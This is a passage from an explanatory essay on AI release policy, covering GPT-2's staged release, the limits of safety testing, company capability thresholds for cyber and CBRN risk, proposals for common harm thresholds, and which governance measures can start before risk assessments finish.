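OpenAI released four sizes of the model over nine months, which *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains as a way to make time for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* stated that misuse, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change the plan to publish the largest version. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported in November what the company and its partners had learned:

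- People gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the medium one.
- Researchers who study extremism could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies.
- A detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, which OpenAI considered too unreliable to use alone.
- OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had done so.

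The small rise from 6.72 to 6.91 made OpenAI more willing to publish. The choice of baseline matters here too, because the rise measured from the medium model was more than four times as large.

The episode shows that a developer can delay a release, learn things in the meantime and then finish the release as planned. Nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, so the episode isn't evidence that the delay prevented harm. Other groups had published larger language models since August, so by November OpenAI was no longer keeping that level of ability from anyone.

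OpenAI was too worried about GPT-2 itself, but its fear was not necessarily foolish, because it had correctly identified a kind of misuse that better models would attract. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat, and it expected more misuse once models wrote more reliably and coherently. Propagandists did later use ChatGPT for forged documents and false articles, though often with little visible effect.

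### Thresholds for models that nobody can clear

Assessors today face a harder problem than OpenAI did in 2019, because tests can more easily show that a system is dangerous than that it is safe. According to Zhang, David Krueger, one of the three critics of evidence-based policy discussed above, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can't show that an AI system is safe.

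One success proves that a model can do a task. If the model fails all *n* attempts, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with the result is about 3/*n*. After 100 failures, the true rate could therefore be 3%, and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Krueger's statement is too strong for weak models, which clearly lack some of the skills an attack requires. But as models improve, they have fewer of these clear gaps.

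A capability threshold commits a developer to stronger safeguards for models that reach it, but the evidence may be inconclusive about whether a model has done so. In that case, a developer that acts only on proof of danger won't add the safeguards, while one that requires the danger to be ruled out will.

As a precaution, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with better protection against theft of the model. It had not established that the model needed these measures, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, though it had done so for earlier models.

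The precaution imposed little burden because the safeguards were narrow and the model stayed on sale. Banning every model until its developer proved it harmless would be much more burdensome. Winter and Bullock object to such strict precaution, and if Krueger is right about tests, the ban would keep strong models off the market indefinitely.

Less than a year later, Anthropic had the same difficulty with the next threshold up. According to Zhang, the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned in February 2026 that clearly ruling this out "may soon be difficult or impossible". It had still released the model publicly, so doubt did not have the same effect at every threshold.

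In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biological threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. A company could judge many models correctly and still be wrong about the one that matters. Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem in engineering, where nine successful launches contributed to engineers neglecting warnings before the space shuttle Challenger was lost.

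Developers can reduce the damage from a late discovery by having safeguards ready. In a post for METR, Righetti separates the date when a company must start building a safeguard from the date when it must work reliably. Using a filter before anyone has proved the need for it gives engineers time to find its weaknesses and reduce the number of harmless scientific questions it blocks.

### Proposals for common thresholds

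Each company sets its own thresholds. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, governments called for thresholds beyond which risks would be severe without safeguards. But *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no universally accepted set. The table compares cyber thresholds from policies published up to February 2026.

| Company | What triggers the threshold | Comparison with a world without the model |
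|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | The model automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | None |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Attackers without generative AI |
| Amazon | The model lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate exploits | Other public tools and research |
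| Anthropic | No threshold; the company dropped a category that it had earlier left undecided | None |

A model could exceed OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, because its skill at attacks may add little harm if attackers already have good tools.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* would have all the companies use the same measure, the harm a model is expected to add each year. It multiplies that figure by an exposure factor, which is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for vetted users and potentially higher for open weights. If the factors were 0.1 for vetted users and 2 for open weights, the model in the hospital example, which adds $130 million of damage with public access, would add $13 million with vetted access and $260 million with open weights. Under a common limit of $100 million, the developer could offer the model only to vetted users.

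This scheme is attractive because it counts the release as well as the model, but its numbers are still too uncertain to enforce. The paper estimates worldwide damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that added $1 billion, a figure California's law uses to define a catastrophe, would raise the central estimate by 0.2%, too little to detect in the annual totals. For biology, the paper finds too little evidence to propose any number.

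Jackson and colleagues propose building a Bayesian network rather than setting a fixed limit. The network is a diagram of linked probabilities in which new evidence about one event changes the estimates for others. In their phishing example, better evidence about how convincingly a model writes could change the estimated risk from an attack. The method suits evidence that arrives bit by bit, but companies could still disagree about the starting probabilities and how much risk to accept.

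Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, define the terms of the test in advance in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They specify who counts as a non-expert, which attacks are in scope and what size of effect matters. In their trial, people with little training planned attacks with or without a model, and experts graded the plans. The experts rated some of the model-assisted plans as equal to expert instruction, but the trial confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

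Amazon both wrote these criteria and ran the trial, and the trial graded plans, which are far from being weapons. Even so, a shared test procedure looks more achievable at present than a shared limit on harm, because companies can agree on who takes part and what counts as success without first agreeing on how many attacks occur worldwide.

### What can start now

Whether a measure should wait depends on its cost, on how easily governments or companies can reverse it, and on whether it would help against several different threats.

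| Measure | Wait for an assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, model registration, whistleblower protection | No | They supply evidence for the assessment |
| Government testers and secure channels for sharing results | No | They take years to build |
| Protection of model weights against theft | No | Nobody can undo a theft |
| Software patches, offline backups, screening of orders for genetic material | No, but an assessment can set priorities | They also stop attackers who don't use AI |
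| Building and testing misuse filters | No | They take months to work well |
| Temporary limits on access | Only for a quick one | The cost grows with every month |
| Licensing, or lasting bans on release or open weights | Yes | They burden harmless users and are hard to reverse |

Temporary limits are the hardest controls to judge, because a limit that is a small burden for a month can become a large one over a year. An official or developer who imposes one should state which question the assessors must answer and when the limit will end. Otherwise, people who favor the limit have little reason to finish the assessment.

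Winter and Bullock recommend conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. A condition of this kind can also end a restriction. A laboratory might limit its exploit-building model to software makers for three months and agree to extend the limit only if the model defeats a simulated hospital network with active defenders. It could also agree to lift the limit early if an open-weight model passes the same test, because the limit would then stop very few criminals while still keeping the capability from hospitals' own security staff.
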